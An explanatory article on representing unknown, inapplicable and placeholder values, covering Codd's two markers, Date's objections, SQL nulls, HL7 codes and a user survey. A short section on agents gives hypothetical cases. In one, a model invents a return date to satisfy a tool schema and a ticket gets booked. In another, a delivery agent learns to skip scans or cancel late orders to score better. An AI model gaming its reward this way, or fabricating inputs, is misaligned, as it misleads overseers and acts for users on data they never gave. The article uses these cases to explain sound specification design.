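# Representing unknown and inapplicable information in objectives and task specifications

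## Unknown, inapplicable and placeholder values

A record can lack a value because the value is unknown or because none exists. Computer scientists have argued since the 1970s about whether and how databases should distinguish these cases. The same problem comes up in instructions and scoring rules for AI systems.

An accountant's entry in a company's staff database might include a name, job title and salary but have empty fields for date of birth and sales commission. The date of birth exists, but nobody entered it when the accountant joined, and the personnel office can get it by asking. The commission field is empty because accountants at this company do not sell anything, so there is no figure to find unless the accountant moves to a sales job. The commission example goes back to a proposal by Edgar Codd, the inventor of the relational database, to use separate markers for the two cases.

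Suppose the software will not save an entry with blanks, so a hurried clerk enters 0 for an accountant's commission and 1900-01-01 for the date of birth. Both pass every check because they are a valid amount and a valid date. But a program that calculates ages will now list the accountant as more than 120 years old, and there is no longer a blank to prompt someone to ask for the real date. The 0 also distorts averages. If four salespeople earned commissions of $3,000, $2,000, $1,000 and $0, their average is $1,500. Adding six accountants at $0 each lowers the average to $600, though nobody earned any less. A careful analyst could correct the commission column by checking job titles, but nothing else in the entry would help them correct the date of birth.

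The date of birth is an *unknown value*, one that exists or will exist but that the system does not have. The commission is an *inapplicable value*, one that does not exist because the property does not apply to the case. A *marker* is a symbol outside a field's ordinary values that shows no value is present. A *placeholder value* is an ordinary, legal value, such as 0, an empty string or a made-up date, that someone enters where a value is missing. Whether a clerk can use a marker or a placeholder depends on the *schema*, the formal description of the fields a record may or must contain and their types. If the schema makes date of birth compulsory and permits only dates, a clerk without the date can enter only a placeholder.

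Markers differ in how much they convey. The null of SQL, the standard database language, doesn't indicate why a value is missing. In *Incomplete Information in Relational Databases*, Imieliński and Lipski started from a narrower null that means "value at present unknown (but the attribute applicable)", so it doesn't cover inapplicable values such as the accountant's commission. They also studied tables with several distinguishable markers, x, y and z. In their example, a timetable lists a databases course on Monday and again on Thursday, with the teacher unknown both times. Putting x in both rows shows that the same person teaches on both days, which a single all-purpose symbol could not show.

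A program can also use an assumption without storing it as a fact. Reiter's 1978 survey, *On Reasoning by Default*, discusses an airline travel system that assumes a person's home town is Palo Alto in the absence of other information. Reiter pointed out that the program may assume this only after failing to deduce a town from everything else it holds, including any rule that people live where their employer is. The program drops the assumption as soon as it has a fact about the person's town. It can't do this with a stored placeholder such as 1900-01-01, because no program can distinguish it from a real date.

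American unemployment records show how a placeholder can mislead. In 2023 a memo from the Labor Department Office of Inspector General, *ETA Needs to Incorporate Data Analytics Capability to Improve Oversight*, reported nearly $1.3 billion in potentially fraudulent pandemic unemployment payments under the Social Security numbers of children under 14 and people aged 100 or more. In a reply that the office published, the agency in charge of the programme objected that many of the centenarians were "pseudo records". States had already caught these frauds and had then changed the dates of birth by a wide margin, to make the records easy to pick out and to keep the victims of the identity theft from losing benefits later.

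Two years later, the same kind of record caused a second alarm. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, announced that more than $382 million had gone to claimants over 115, claimants between one and five, and claimants with birth dates in the future. Former officials quoted in Bloomberg Law's *DOGE Overhypes Unemployment Audit Result, Ex-Labor Officials Say* (2025) thought that DOGE had misread the data, and Fortune (2025) traced the toddlers and centenarians to pseudo claims. The agency's reply covered "many" of the old-age claims, not all, so some of the payments may have been improper. For the pseudo claims, the states had a date on file and replaced it on purpose, so the date was withheld rather than unknown or inapplicable. A placeholder doesn't show which of these three reasons applies.

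### Zeros, empty lists and undefined results

A salesperson who sold nothing this quarter has a true commission of 0, which someone can verify by checking the sales. That zero belongs in the average, unlike the accountants' zeros.

An empty list can be a finding in the same way. A patient who takes no medicines has an empty medication list, and so does a patient who arrived unconscious and couldn't be asked. HL7, which publishes standards for exchanging health records, defines six codes in its *Generated Narrative* to tell such lists apart. "Nil known" means that a clinician has judged, after reasonable investigation, that there is nothing to list. Its definition explicitly bars computers from using it as a default when they lack other information. Separate codes cover a question nobody has asked, information that someone withheld, and the unconscious patient.

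A calculation can be undefined even when none of its inputs are missing. Average commission per sale is total commission divided by the number of sales, so for the salesperson who sold nothing it is 0/0. This has no definite value, because any number multiplied by 0 gives 0. Many computer systems return a special result for 0/0, called NaN ("not a number"). Gathering more information will not help, because both zeros are correct. Whoever designed the calculation has to decide whether an average makes sense for that person at all.

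HL7's *CodeSystem* (2019), a list of reasons why a data element is missing, has fifteen codes. "Unknown" covers a value that ought to exist. Four narrower codes under it record that the person did not know, the person declined to answer, nobody asked, or the value may become available later. "Not applicable" is a separate top-level code for cases with no proper value, and "not a number" comes under "error". "Masked", for information withheld for privacy or security, would roughly fit the altered dates of birth. Fifteen codes are probably more than most databases need, and each extra code is another that a clerk can get wrong. But without separate codes for "nobody asked" and "does not apply", a hospital cannot tell which patients it still has to ask.

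### Closed-world and open-world readings

The gaps in the accountant's entry are easy to see because the fields are there but empty. Often, though, an item is missing from a list that has no field for it, and the reader has to decide what its absence means. *On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977; published as a book chapter in 1978) describes two ways to decide.

On the *closed-world reading*, whatever the database does not state or imply counts as false. In Reiter's example, someone who finds no entry in an airline database for Air Canada flight 103 between Vancouver and Toulouse concludes that the flight does not connect them. On the *open-world reading*, whatever the database does not state or imply remains unknown.

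The closed-world reading saves a lot of writing. Reiter gave a table of four teachers and three students, in which four of the twelve possible pairs appear. Under the open-world reading, the question "Who does not teach student B?" yields no names, because nothing in the table rules anyone out. To get an answer, someone would have to add the eight negative facts by hand. The closed-world reading yields the two teachers whom the table does not pair with B, which is what most people would expect. For an airline, the negative facts are all the pairs of cities it does not connect, far too many to list.

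Stated formally, the rule starts from a database DB and looks at every basic statement P(c), meaning that some property or relation P holds of some named things c. Wherever DB does not prove P(c), the rule adds the negation:

N = { not P(c) : DB does not prove P(c) }

A closed-world answer is one that follows from DB and N together. This requires the database to be complete, so that, in Reiter's words, "there are no gaps in our knowledge". In the survey of defaults, Reiter supposed that nobody knew whether Air Canada flew directly from Vancouver to Chicago. The schedule would not list the flight, and a closed-world reader would conclude that no such flight existed.

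Partial knowledge causes worse trouble because it can make the rule produce a contradiction. Suppose a patient is recorded as allergic to penicillin or latex, but nobody knows which. Neither allergy can be proved from the record, so the rule adds that the patient is not allergic to penicillin and not allergic to latex, which contradicts the original entry. Reiter gave the abstract form of this example and showed that the contradiction cannot arise in a consistent Horn database, where no statement offers a choice between positive facts. HL7's standard for allergy records, *Resource AllergyIntolerance*, avoids the problem in practice with a separate entry for each suspected substance, each with the status "unconfirmed".

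The closed-world reading suits allergies poorly. An airline's timetable can be complete because the airline decides which flights it runs, but nobody decides which allergies a patient has, so a list of them may be incomplete. HL7 therefore tells implementers to distinguish patients with no known allergies from those whose records omit allergies and those whose allergies nobody has reviewed. It prefers an explicit entry, "No known allergies", to an empty list. Even that entry means only that the patient and the clinic know of none, and the standard has a procedure for correcting it if an allergy is discovered.

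How the entry is coded also matters. In a 2021 ballot on the American version of the standard, a reviewer objected that the same code was used for "no known allergies" and for patients nobody had asked. Only a second field, the verification status, distinguished them. A program or a person might skip that field, and a patient might be harmed. HL7 accepted the objection with modifications, by 22 votes to none with one abstention. The current draft of HL7's *US Core AllergyIntolerance Profile* has a separate code for each situation.

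In Oracle's clinical records system, Soarian Clinicals, an empty reply to a query about allergies means that nobody has asked the patient about them. This works as long as every program that receives the reply follows the same rule. A programmer used to flight timetables would take the same reply to mean that the patient has no allergies.

### Reward functions, agents, tool calls and benchmarks

In AI, an *agent* is a program that takes a series of actions towards a goal and observes the results as it goes. It may control a character in a game or a robot in a warehouse. Many recent agents are language models (programs that produce text) connected to other software. In reinforcement learning, developers train an agent by trial and error, using a *reward function* that assigns a number to what the agent does or brings about. The developers may want parcels to arrive on time, but training adjusts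 the agent to increase that number.

A language model uses other software through a *tool call*, a structured request with values in named fields that another program carries out. A schema describes the fields. For example, a model may be booking flights for a traveller who has not mentioned a return date. The traveller may want to come back on a day the model does not know, in which case it should ask, or may be going one way, in which case there is no return date. If the schema requires a return date, the model may fill in a plausible one, and the booking program may well buy the ticket.

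A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule that developers use to compare systems. Its designers must decide how to score unanswered questions and how to handle tasks that nobody could complete. Their choices affect later systems as well as the ranking of current ones, because developers tend to keep changes that raise the score.

In all of these settings, how a missing value is encoded affects what a system does as well as what a reader believes. A reader who sees a claimant aged 115 can question the age. Reinforcement learning has no such check built in, so if a placeholder makes some odd behaviour score well, training will tend to produce more of that behaviour.

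Suppose a delivery agent loses one point for each day a parcel is late. On-time parcels score 0, and the worst ones arrive five days late and score −5. Some parcels have no recorded delivery date, either because the agent did not scan them on arrival (unknown) or because the customer cancelled the order (inapplicable). The designer wants one stand-in score for both. If it is 0, every late parcel scores better unscanned, so training favours an agent that skips the scan. Removing that advantage requires a stand-in of −5 or lower. But the agent would then lose at least five points for a cancelled order unless it delivered the parcel anyway, which would score 0 if on time. Removing the advantage of delivering cancelled orders requires a stand-in of at least 0, so no single score removes both advantages.

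With a separate marker for each case, the designer can have someone trace the unscanned parcels and give the cancelled orders neither reward nor penalty. An agent that can cancel orders would still score better by cancelling the late ones.

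## Codd's two markers against Date's default values

Separate markers for unknown and inapplicable values predate Codd. In 1962 a working group of CODASYL, the industry body behind the programming language COBOL, proposed at least two symbols for every property, Ω for "non-applicable" data and Θ for "missing" data, so that nobody would confuse either with a real zero or blank. *Missing Data in the Relational Model* (Morrissett, 2013) traces the history from that proposal to 1975, when a study group designing a general database architecture for the American standards body ANSI named fourteen kinds of null.

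| Kind of null | Example or subdivisions |
|---|---|
| Not valid for this individual | Maiden name of a male employee |
| Valid, but does not exist yet | Married name of an unmarried woman |
| Exists, but nobody may store it | An employee's religion |
| Exists, but not knowable | Last efficiency rating from another company |
| Exists, but not stored yet | Medical history of a new employee |
| Stored, then deleted | |
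| Stored, but not available yet | |
| Available, but changing | Four stages of an unfinished update |
| Available, but of doubtful validity | Possible failure in acquiring or in maintaining the data |
| Available, but invalid | "Not too bad" and "too bad" |
| Secured for a whole class of data | |
| Secured for one individual | |
| Secured at this time | |
| Derived from another null | |

A man's maiden name is clearly inapplicable. An unmarried woman's married name is harder to classify, because she may never marry, or may marry and keep her own name. Morrissett points out that doubtful data may not be missing.

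Codd's relational model, in which all data sit in tables, had no provision for missing values when he first published it. In 1979 he added a single null, meaning "value at present unknown". He split it into two markers in a paper for SIGMOD Record (1986) and gave the full rules in a 1990 book. He accepted that missing data could be classified in many other ways, but thought that only two kinds justified general support from database software at that time. Most of the ANSI kinds would therefore share a marker. For example, an employee's religion, which the company is not allowed to store, would have the same marker as a medical history that nobody has entered yet, though only the medical history is worth trying to obtain.

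### A-marks and I-marks

Codd's *A-mark* stands for a value that is missing but applicable, and his *I-mark* for one that is missing and inapplicable. The accountant with no recorded date of birth gets an A-mark in that column and an I-mark under commission. Neither mark is a value, so the same two marks work in columns of numbers, dates or text. Codd considered giving each unknown value its own symbol, like the x, y and z that Imieliński and Lipski studied, but judged that the additional deductions would rarely justify the extra work. Two A-marks may therefore stand for the same date or different ones.

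The database designer decides which marks each column may contain, within fixed limits. A primary key, the column or columns that identify a row, may contain neither mark. A foreign key, which refers to a row by its primary key, may contain an A-mark but never an I-mark. The limit on foreign keys causes trouble when, for example, each employee's row has a foreign key naming the employee's manager. The company president has no manager, but Codd's rule forbids the I-mark that would record this, and an A-mark would wrongly indicate that the president has a manager whose name is unknown.

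Codd also controlled who could change a mark. Anyone allowed to update a column can replace an A-mark with a value, or a value with an A-mark. Setting or removing an I-mark takes special authorisation, and the change must also satisfy the database's other rules. A payroll clerk could fill in the accountant's date of birth but not enter a $500 commission. Codd compared the I-mark to a rule that applies to one person instead of to everyone. The restriction also blocks corrections, so a clerk who notices that an I-mark was set by mistake cannot remove it.

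The system itself creates only A-marks. It puts one in every row of a new column and in every gap left by an outer join, an operation that combines two tables and keeps rows with no match. If a manager joins the staff table to a list of company cars, an employee without a car gets an A-mark, as though the employee had a car that nobody had identified. Someone with authority can change it to an I-mark, so an I-mark always records a person's decision. HL7 similarly forbids computers from using "nil known" as a default.

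For arithmetic, Codd ranked I-marks above A-marks and A-marks above values. The result takes the higher rank. If x is an ordinary number:

x + A = A

x + I = I

A + A = A

A + I = I

I + I = I

The order of the two terms makes no difference. The same pattern holds for subtraction, multiplication, division and joining two pieces of text.

### Commission in sums and averages

Suppose an accountant earns a salary of $50,000 and has an I-mark for commission. Under Codd's rules, salary plus commission is I, so a query for the accountant's total income returns "inapplicable." The correct total is $50,000, which the database would return if it stored 0 for the commission or followed a rule in which x + I = x.

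Codd rejected both repairs because they distort averages. In the previous section's example, entering zeros for the six accountants lowers the average from the four salespeople's $1,500 to $600, and the database gives no warning. Codd wrote that with I-marks, a request for the average would return an I-mark, which would alert the user to the mistake. The zeros also make the accountants indistinguishable from the salesperson who sold nothing.

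The right treatment of the accountants' commissions therefore depends on the question. They count as zero in total income but are left out of an average commission. Codd's scheme partly allows for this. A command that computes a statistic can temporarily replace every A-mark with one value and every I-mark with another. In his example, a departmental salary budget uses the highest known salary in place of any unknown one. If two people earn $40,000 and $55,000 and a third salary is unknown, the budget comes to $150,000, and the A-mark stays in the record. Codd defined these substitutions for statistics over a column, though, so they do not settle how to add salary and commission within one accountant's row.

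Codd's account of averages is also inconsistent. Directly after promising an I-mark as a warning, he specified that statistical functions ignore marks unless the command contains other instructions. A plain request for the average commission would then return $1,500, which is probably the average the user wanted, but without the promised warning. The user would have to ask for a mark to get one, and someone who has forgotten about the accountants is unlikely to do so.

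Ignoring marks is riskier for unknown values than for inapplicable ones. If a fifth salesperson's commission has not been entered yet, the database adds up the other four and reports a total of $6,000, which may be too low. Codd's design includes a general indicator that turns on whenever a command encounters a missing value, but it helps only if the program that sent the command checks it.

The rule A + I = I has another problem. Suppose a new accountant's salary is not on file yet. The total income is the salary, which exists and which the personnel office could look up. The correct result is an A-mark, but Codd's rule returns an I-mark, which discourages people from looking up the salary.

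### Three and four truth values

A question about a missing value may have no definite answer. If an employee's date of birth is unknown, the database cannot determine whether "born after 1 January 1966" is true or false. Codd called this result "maybe". In his three-valued logic, NOT leaves maybe unchanged, and AND and OR work as follows.

| P | Q | P AND Q | P OR Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true |
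| true | maybe | maybe | true |
| true | false | false | true |
| maybe | maybe | maybe | maybe |
| maybe | false | false | maybe |
| false | false | false | false |

An ordinary query returns only the rows for which the whole condition is true. A user who wants the doubtful rows has to add the word MAYBE.

In 1986 Codd had two marks but still no fourth truth value. By 1990 he had divided maybe into *a*, for conditions that depend on an unknown value, and *i*, for those that depend on an inapplicable one. NOT leaves each unchanged. With *t* for true and *f* for false, his table for AND is:

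| AND | t | a | i | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **t** | t | a | i | f |
| **a** | a | a | i | f |
| **i** | i | i | i | f |
| **f** | f | f | f | f |

His table for OR is:

| OR | t | a | i | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **t** | t | t | t | t |
| **a** | t | a | a | a |
| **i** | t | a | i | f |
| **f** | t | a | f | f |

Codd illustrated the gain with a query for employees whose salary is over 11,000 and whose bonus is under 4,000.

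| Employee | Salary | Bonus | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rook | 10,000 | I-mark | f |
| Knight (E912) | A-mark | 2,000 | a |
| Knight (E239) | 12,000 | 1,800 | t |
| Pawn | A-mark | I-mark | i |
| King | 15,000 | A-mark | a |
| Bishop | I-mark | 2,500 | i |

The best argument for having two marks is probably that they let the personnel office see which missing values to look up. With a single null, four of these people would come out as maybe. Two marks show that the office should look up the first Knight's salary and King's bonus, since either could add a name to the list. Looking up Pawn's salary could not add one, because Pawn cannot have a bonus.

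The logic mishandles conditions whose truth doesn't depend on the missing value. For example, an ordinary query for employees born before, on or after 1 January 1966 should return everyone, but it omits any employee whose date of birth is unknown, because each of the three comparisons evaluates to maybe and so does the whole condition. Codd called this "incorrect, but not traumatically incorrect" and thought it enough for now to warn users against such conditions. The computer scientist John Grant had already raised the problem against Codd's single null. He proposed substituting the possible values for the null and returning true if the condition held for all of them. Morrissett found no evidence that any database system had adopted the method.

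A stranger result appears in the OR table, where *i* OR *f* is *f*. Suppose a query asks for employees who were born after 1 January 1950 or earned more than $1,000 in commission, and one employee is an accountant born in 1940. The birth condition is false and the commission condition is *i*, so the table makes the whole condition false. Although the entry looks like a misprint, Morrissett's copy of the tables has it too, and it makes some sense. Throughout the *i* row, the result is the truth value of the other condition, as if the inapplicable condition had been left out of the query. The accountant meets neither condition, so false is a reasonable answer.

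But the entry breaks one of De Morgan's laws, by which "not (P or Q)" means the same as "(not P) and (not Q)". Suppose a manager wants the employees who meet neither condition. The query can negate the whole OR, or it can negate each part and join them with AND, and most programmers would treat the two versions as interchangeable. The first version gives NOT *f*, which is true, so the accountant appears in the list. The second gives *t* AND *i*, which is *i*, so the accountant is left out.

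Codd also claimed, incorrectly, that replacing both *a* and *i* with maybe turns the four-valued tables into the three-valued ones. In the four-valued table, *i* OR *f* is false, but in the three-valued table, maybe OR false is maybe. Changing the four-valued entry to *i* would make his claim correct, but it would not fully restore De Morgan's laws, which also require "not (P and Q)" to mean the same as "(not P) or (not Q)". If P is *a* and Q is *i*, the first expression is *i* and the second is *a*. An ordinary query would omit the row under either wording, but a search for unknown cases worth following up would find it only under the second.

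Codd made other slips. He evaluated "A-mark = I-mark" as false in one passage and as *i* in another. His rule for duplicate rows lets a mark match any value if the two rows have equal values in some other column. A row with department D12 and a salary of 10,000 would therefore duplicate a row with department D12 and an unknown salary, and the system would delete one of them, but Codd's own worked example keeps both. He admitted that he did not feel his treatment of missing data had "such a solid theoretical foundation" as the rest of the model.

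### Date's objections to nulls

Chris Date, a database writer and former colleague of Codd's at IBM, was the best-known critic of Codd's approach. In O'Reilly's *What's Wrong with Nulls?*, Date complains that nulls inevitably bring in a third truth value, whereas the relational model uses ordinary two-valued logic. Wragg's student essay *Are Nulls Evil* retells one of Date's examples of why this might matter. A database lists suppliers and parts, each with a city, and someone asks for every supplier-part pair whose cities differ or whose supplier is not in Paris.

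Suppose the part is in London and nobody has recorded the supplier's city. If the supplier is in Paris, the cities differ, and if it is anywhere else, it is not in Paris, so the pair belongs in the answer either way. But both comparisons involve the missing city, so both are maybe and the query omits the pair. Codd's advice to avoid conditions that are always true doesn't help here, because this condition is false when both the supplier and the part are in Paris. The answer is certain only because of the part's location, which the person writing the query may not know.

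Wragg also reports a reply from C. Rubinson, who held that the query should allow for missing cities. Such a query is more complicated, and people who forget to write it will get an incomplete list that looks complete. In a user study of queries that behave differently under two-valued and three-valued logic, Libkin and Peterfreund (2023, *SQL Nulls and Two-Valued Logic*) found that users consistently preferred the two-valued version. This supports Date's complaint about three-valued logic, but it is weaker support for getting rid of nulls, since a database can store nulls and still make every comparison true or false.

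Date's other objection was that having two kinds of marker invites adding ever more. According to Morrissett, Date distinguished seven kinds of null: inapplicable, unknown, nonexistent, undefined, invalid, not supplied, and the empty set. For example, a taxpayer number is applicable to a new employee who has not yet applied for one, but it does not exist. In the lecture *How To Handle Missing Information Without Using NULL* (2012), Date's frequent co-author Hugh Darwen asks how many reasons there can be for something to be "missing". If each of Date's seven kinds had its own truth value alongside true and false, there would be nine truth values, and the tables for AND and OR would grow from 16 entries each to 81.

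This is a good argument against giving every reason its own truth value, but not against recording reasons. HL7's fifteen codes for missing data need no truth tables because they are ordinary data that a program can read. Morrissett's dissertation uses the same idea in a model built on the database system MySQL. A separate table records what is missing and why, while queries keep three truth values, so a designer can add a new reason without changing the logic.

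### Default values and Codd's six objections

Date's early alternative was to declare, for each column that may have gaps, an ordinary value that means "missing", such as "???" for a column of cities. Date regarded this as a practical measure while the problem of missing data remained poorly understood. It is more careful than the hurried clerk's use of 1900-01-01, because the declaration is recorded and the designer can choose a string that is not the name of any city. It also removes the third truth value, since "???" either equals "London" or does not.

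Codd replied with an example of five suppliers. Jones is in London, Smith in Bristol and Eiffel in Paris, while Dupont and Grid have the default value "???" for their city. A query for suppliers not in London returns Smith, Eiffel, Dupont and Grid, although Dupont and Grid may well be in London. With A-marks, the same query returns only Smith and Eiffel, and adding MAYBE returns Dupont and Grid. A user of default values could get the shorter list by also excluding "???", but would have to remember that the column uses that code.

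Date's Paris example turns out much the same way. With the part in London and "???" as the supplier's city, the two values differ, so the query correctly returns the pair, which certainly belongs in the result but is missed when the supplier's city is null. If the part is in Paris, "???" still differs from "Paris", so the query returns the pair even though the supplier could also be in Paris, in which case the pair may not belong.

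Critics had complained that Codd's approach forced users to separate "not in London" from "known not to be in London". Codd answered that default values force the same distinction on them, and the example bears him out. He went on to list six objections to the scheme:

1. It provides a way to represent missing data but no tools for handling them.
2. It makes the database test its rules when someone enters the row, which is too early if a value is missing.
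3. The code for "missing" can differ from column to column, even between columns of the same type, and everyone has to keep track.
4. The methods for dealing with the codes end up inside many separate programs, probably inconsistent and poorly documented.
5. The database treats a missing value as just another value.
6. The whole approach goes back to the improvised methods that people used before relational databases.

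The sixth is more a complaint about the scheme's origins than a separate fault, and the third and fourth describe problems that a disciplined organisation could reduce. The second is more serious. Codd gave the example of a company in which each department works on one type of contract, either government or non-government. Two employees whose departments are unknown work on different types of contract, so they must belong to different departments. If both rows contain the code "??" for the department, the database treats it as a single department with two contract types and rejects the second row entered, though both rows are correct.

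Date had used a similar example to argue against nulls. He argued that the database must either treat the two nulls as different or reject the second row because it might break the rule. Codd proposed postponing the test for each row until someone supplies the department. This works, but it is needed partly because of how the table is designed. If the contract type were stored in a table with one row per department, the employees' rows could not conflict over it.

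Codd accepted one use of default values. When a bank branch opens an account and the clerk leaves out the branch code, the system can fill it in based on the clerk's terminal. Codd did not count this as missing data, because the code is never absent from the stored record. The terminal provides evidence about the branch, unlike a placeholder birth date such as 1900-01-01, which isn't based on any evidence. But if a clerk opens an account on behalf of another branch, the record will contain a wrong code that looks the same as a correct one.

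### Splitting tables so that no cell is empty

Date later favoured what he and Darwen call decomposition, which uses neither markers nor default values. As Date explains in O'Reilly's *A Relational Approach to Missing Information*, the designer splits any table that seems to need nulls into tables that don't. He describes the method as similar, though not identical, to one that David McGoveran proposed in 1994. *The Third Manifesto* (Date and Darwen, 2014), their blueprint for database systems, includes "No nulls" in a list of prohibitions.

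For the company with the accountants, the designer might keep a staff table with everyone's name, job and salary, and add three tables for commission. One would list people and the amounts they earned, another the people whose commission is unknown, and a third the people who cannot earn any. Each row records a fact, such as "this person cannot earn commission". The designer can add another table to record another reason for a missing commission, and the logic stays two-valued.

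With separate tables, the commission example is easy to handle. The average commission is $1,500, calculated only from the table of amounts. For total income, the query adds salary and commission for people in that table and uses salary alone for people who cannot earn commission. People whose commission is unknown have to go in a separate list. The president's lack of a manager is just as easy to record. The president has no row in the table of employees and their managers, and is listed instead in a table of people without a manager.

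There is some theoretical support for keeping two truth values when nulls mark inapplicable values. *Relational Algebra and Calculus with SQL Null Values* (2022) shows that if null means only "inapplicable", a database with nulls describes a single, complete state of affairs, and ordinary logic can express it without a special null element. If a null doesn't indicate why the value is missing, several states of affairs remain possible. On this account, the accountant's I-mark needs no truth value of its own, because there is no doubt about the accountant's commission.

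Unknown values remain difficult even when tables are decomposed to avoid nulls. In a decomposed version of Date's Paris example, the supplier's name is in a table of suppliers whose city is unknown. A query that compares recorded cities leaves out that supplier and so omits the pair, just as a query with nulls does. The answer is correct for the recorded cities, but the user wanted to know about the actual ones. To get the pair back, the user needs either a query that explicitly includes the unknown cases or a method like Grant's for reasoning about possible values.

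Decomposition also takes more work. Splitting the commission and date-of-birth columns turns one staff table into six, since each employee needs either a row with their date of birth or a row marking it as unknown. The database must check that each employee appears in exactly one of the three commission tables. If an accountant moves to sales, somebody has to delete a row from one table and add a row to another in a single step, or the database will briefly have no information about that employee's commission.

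## SQL's single null in use

SQL uses the same null for every missing value, so the accountant's unknown date of birth and inapplicable commission look the same. It adopted neither Codd's second marker nor Date's default values. In the late 1980s, people working on the SQL standard proposed letting users define several kinds of null, but the standard did not change, as Toussaint, Guagliardo and colleagues (2022) recount in *Troubles with Nulls, Views from the Users*.

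Comparing anything with a null, even the same null, gives *unknown*, which follows the same rules as Codd's "maybe" under AND, OR and NOT. As in Codd's scheme, a query returns only the rows for which its condition, written in the WHERE clause, is true. *No More Nulls!* (Wang, 2023) gives the example of a query for all rows in which x = x, which omits every row where x is null.

Few people would write that condition on purpose, but a query can depend on it without the programmer noticing. *How Can We Shrink the Family of Test Databases?* (2026) gives an example from a family tree in which Alice has a child and an unknown parent. One query lists parent-child pairs where the child also has a child. Another lists pairs where the parent has any child, which should include every pair. Only the first query returns Alice and her unknown parent, because the second has to match the unknown parent with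 itself.

Libkin and Peterfreund point out that other parts of SQL follow different rules. A constraint, a rule that stored data must satisfy, rejects a row only if the rule is false for that row. A rule that commissions must be at least 0 therefore accepts the accountant's null, although a search for commissions of at least 0 leaves the accountant out. When SQL groups rows, it treats all nulls as equal. A report that groups employees by manager would put the company president, who has no manager, in the same group as new employees whose managers nobody has entered.

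### How one null empties a NOT IN query

Guagliardo and Libkin, in *Correctness of SQL Queries on Databases with Nulls*, use a bookshop with three orders, Ord1, Ord2 and Ord3. The payments table has two rows, one for Ord1 and one for Ord2. To find the unpaid orders, someone writes:

```
SELECT order_id FROM Orders
WHERE order_id NOT IN (SELECT order_id FROM Payments)
```

The query correctly returns Ord3. Suppose the second payment has a null instead of an order number. NOT IN is shorthand for a chain of "not equal" comparisons joined by AND, according to *Row and Array Comparisons* in the manual for PostgreSQL, a widely used free database system. An order therefore qualifies only if its number differs from Ord1 and from null.

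| Order | Differs from Ord1 | Differs from null | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord1 | false | unknown | false |
| Ord2 | true | unknown | unknown |
| Ord3 | true | unknown | unknown |

The condition isn't true for any row, so the result is empty. A manager would probably conclude that customers had paid for everything, though two payments cannot cover three orders. The database reports no error, and the same thing would happen with a million orders.

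The empty result is either cautious or wrong, depending on why the order number is missing, and SQL uses the same null for either reason. If a clerk forgot to enter the number, the payment could be for Ord2 or Ord3, and the tables do not show which one is unpaid. But if the payment is a deposit that does not belong to any order, both orders are unpaid and the query should return them.

The database blog boringSQL recommends writing such queries with NOT EXISTS instead, which keeps an order unless some payment matches it. A comparison with null doesn't count as a match, so the query returns Ord2 and Ord3. That result is right for the deposit, but if the clerk forgot the number, the list may include an order that someone has paid for.

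A third method, EXCEPT, removes from one list everything that appears in another and treats two nulls as equal. Aref, Libkin and Martens (2026), in *Time to Move on*, compare all three methods on a first list containing 1 and null and a second containing only null. NOT IN returns nothing, NOT EXISTS returns both items, and EXCEPT returns only 1. Without nulls or duplicates, the three methods always return the same result. Because of this mismatch, the bug-finding tool in *A Set-Theoretic Approach to Detecting Logic Bugs in DBMS Inner Join Optimizations* (2026) accepts only columns without nulls. Otherwise, it would report differences that are not bugs.

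PostgreSQL 19, released in November 2026, can run NOT IN queries more efficiently "when NULLs are not present", according to its release notes (2026). The change affects only speed. If a null is possible, the query runs as before and gives the same empty result.

### Adding a null and summing over one

In SQL, 30 + NULL is NULL, but the SUM of a column containing 30 and NULL is 30, because SUM skips nulls. If there is nothing to add up, PostgreSQL returns null instead of 0.

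The two rules can give different totals for the same payroll. Suppose a salesperson has a salary of $40,000 and a commission of $3,000, and an accountant has a salary of $50,000 and a null commission. If the query adds salary and commission for each person and sums the results, the accountant's total is null, SUM skips it, and the payroll comes to $43,000. If the query sums each column first, the payroll comes to $90,000 plus $3,000, or $93,000. The second figure is correct because the accountant earns no commission. It might be too low if the second person were a salesperson whose commission nobody had entered.

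SQL's COALESCE function can replace a null with a chosen value inside a query, leaving the stored record unchanged. Replacing the accountant's null with 0 gives the right total income, but the function uses the same substitute for every null in the column, so a salesperson's unrecorded commission also counts as 0. Codd's two marks would have allowed one substitute for inapplicable values and another for unknown ones.

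### A survey of database users

Toussaint, Guagliardo, Libkin and Sequeda put a 34-item questionnaire online for four months to learn how people who work with databases understand nulls and whether they like SQL's results. They advertised it on the blog and in the monthly mailing of data.world, a data company, and through academic mailing lists, Reddit and Slack channels for particular database systems. Of the 175 people who took part, 94 finished, taking about 45 minutes on average. Nearly three quarters of the participants were practitioners rather than academics.

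One question asked what a null can mean, and participants could choose several answers.

| Meaning | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Inapplicable: no value exists | Over 85% |
| No information about the value | Over 60% |
| Unknown: a value exists | Nearly 40% |
| Dirty data or a bug | Nearly 35% |
| A known value, not recorded as such | About 20% |

Participants chose 23 combinations of these meanings, and only 19% chose "inapplicable" alone. The top figure, for "inapplicable", also depends on the wording. The survey had two options for inapplicable values, and 84% ticked "the value does not exist" but only 59% ticked "non-applicable field". Some people may have ticked the first because the record contained no value, whether or not one existed in the world. If only the second option counted, "no information" would come first with 64%, though inapplicable would still be well ahead of unknown.

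For some queries, participants saw a small table and built the result they wanted. With NOT IN, 84.5% wanted more rows than SQL returns, and most of them wanted what NOT EXISTS would give. With NOT EXISTS, 78.3% agreed with SQL. Participants were fairly happy with SQL's arithmetic, rating its answer to 30 + NULL 3.8 out of 5 on average. They rated its SUM over 30 and NULL lower, at 3.4, and a third of them preferred a different answer.

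Toussaint and colleagues then looked for a link between the meanings people chose and the results they wanted. They described each participant with eight yes-or-no variables, covering those meanings, job and experience with SQL, and trained three kinds of statistical model to predict who would agree with SQL. For most queries, no model did better than always guessing the more common response. For NOT IN, for example, the best model and this fixed guess were both right 84% of the time. They concluded that no rule derived from the meaning of null could satisfy everyone.

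That conclusion should be treated with caution because the models were tested on a fifth of the data, at most 35 people, and the test could easily have missed a moderate link. More importantly, participants chose meanings for nulls in general, not for the particular null in each query. Someone who thinks a null can mean either unknown or inapplicable might want different results for the forgotten order number and the deposit, which the survey did not test.

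The participants were also volunteers. People annoyed by nulls were probably more willing to spend 45 minutes on the subject, and others dropped out before finishing. Everyone used the same link, so the researchers could not tell which channel each person came from. They described the responses as indications and called for random sampling and interviews. Such a large majority complained about NOT IN that a moderate bias probably would not account for it, but the percentages may not hold for database users in general.

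### Certain answers

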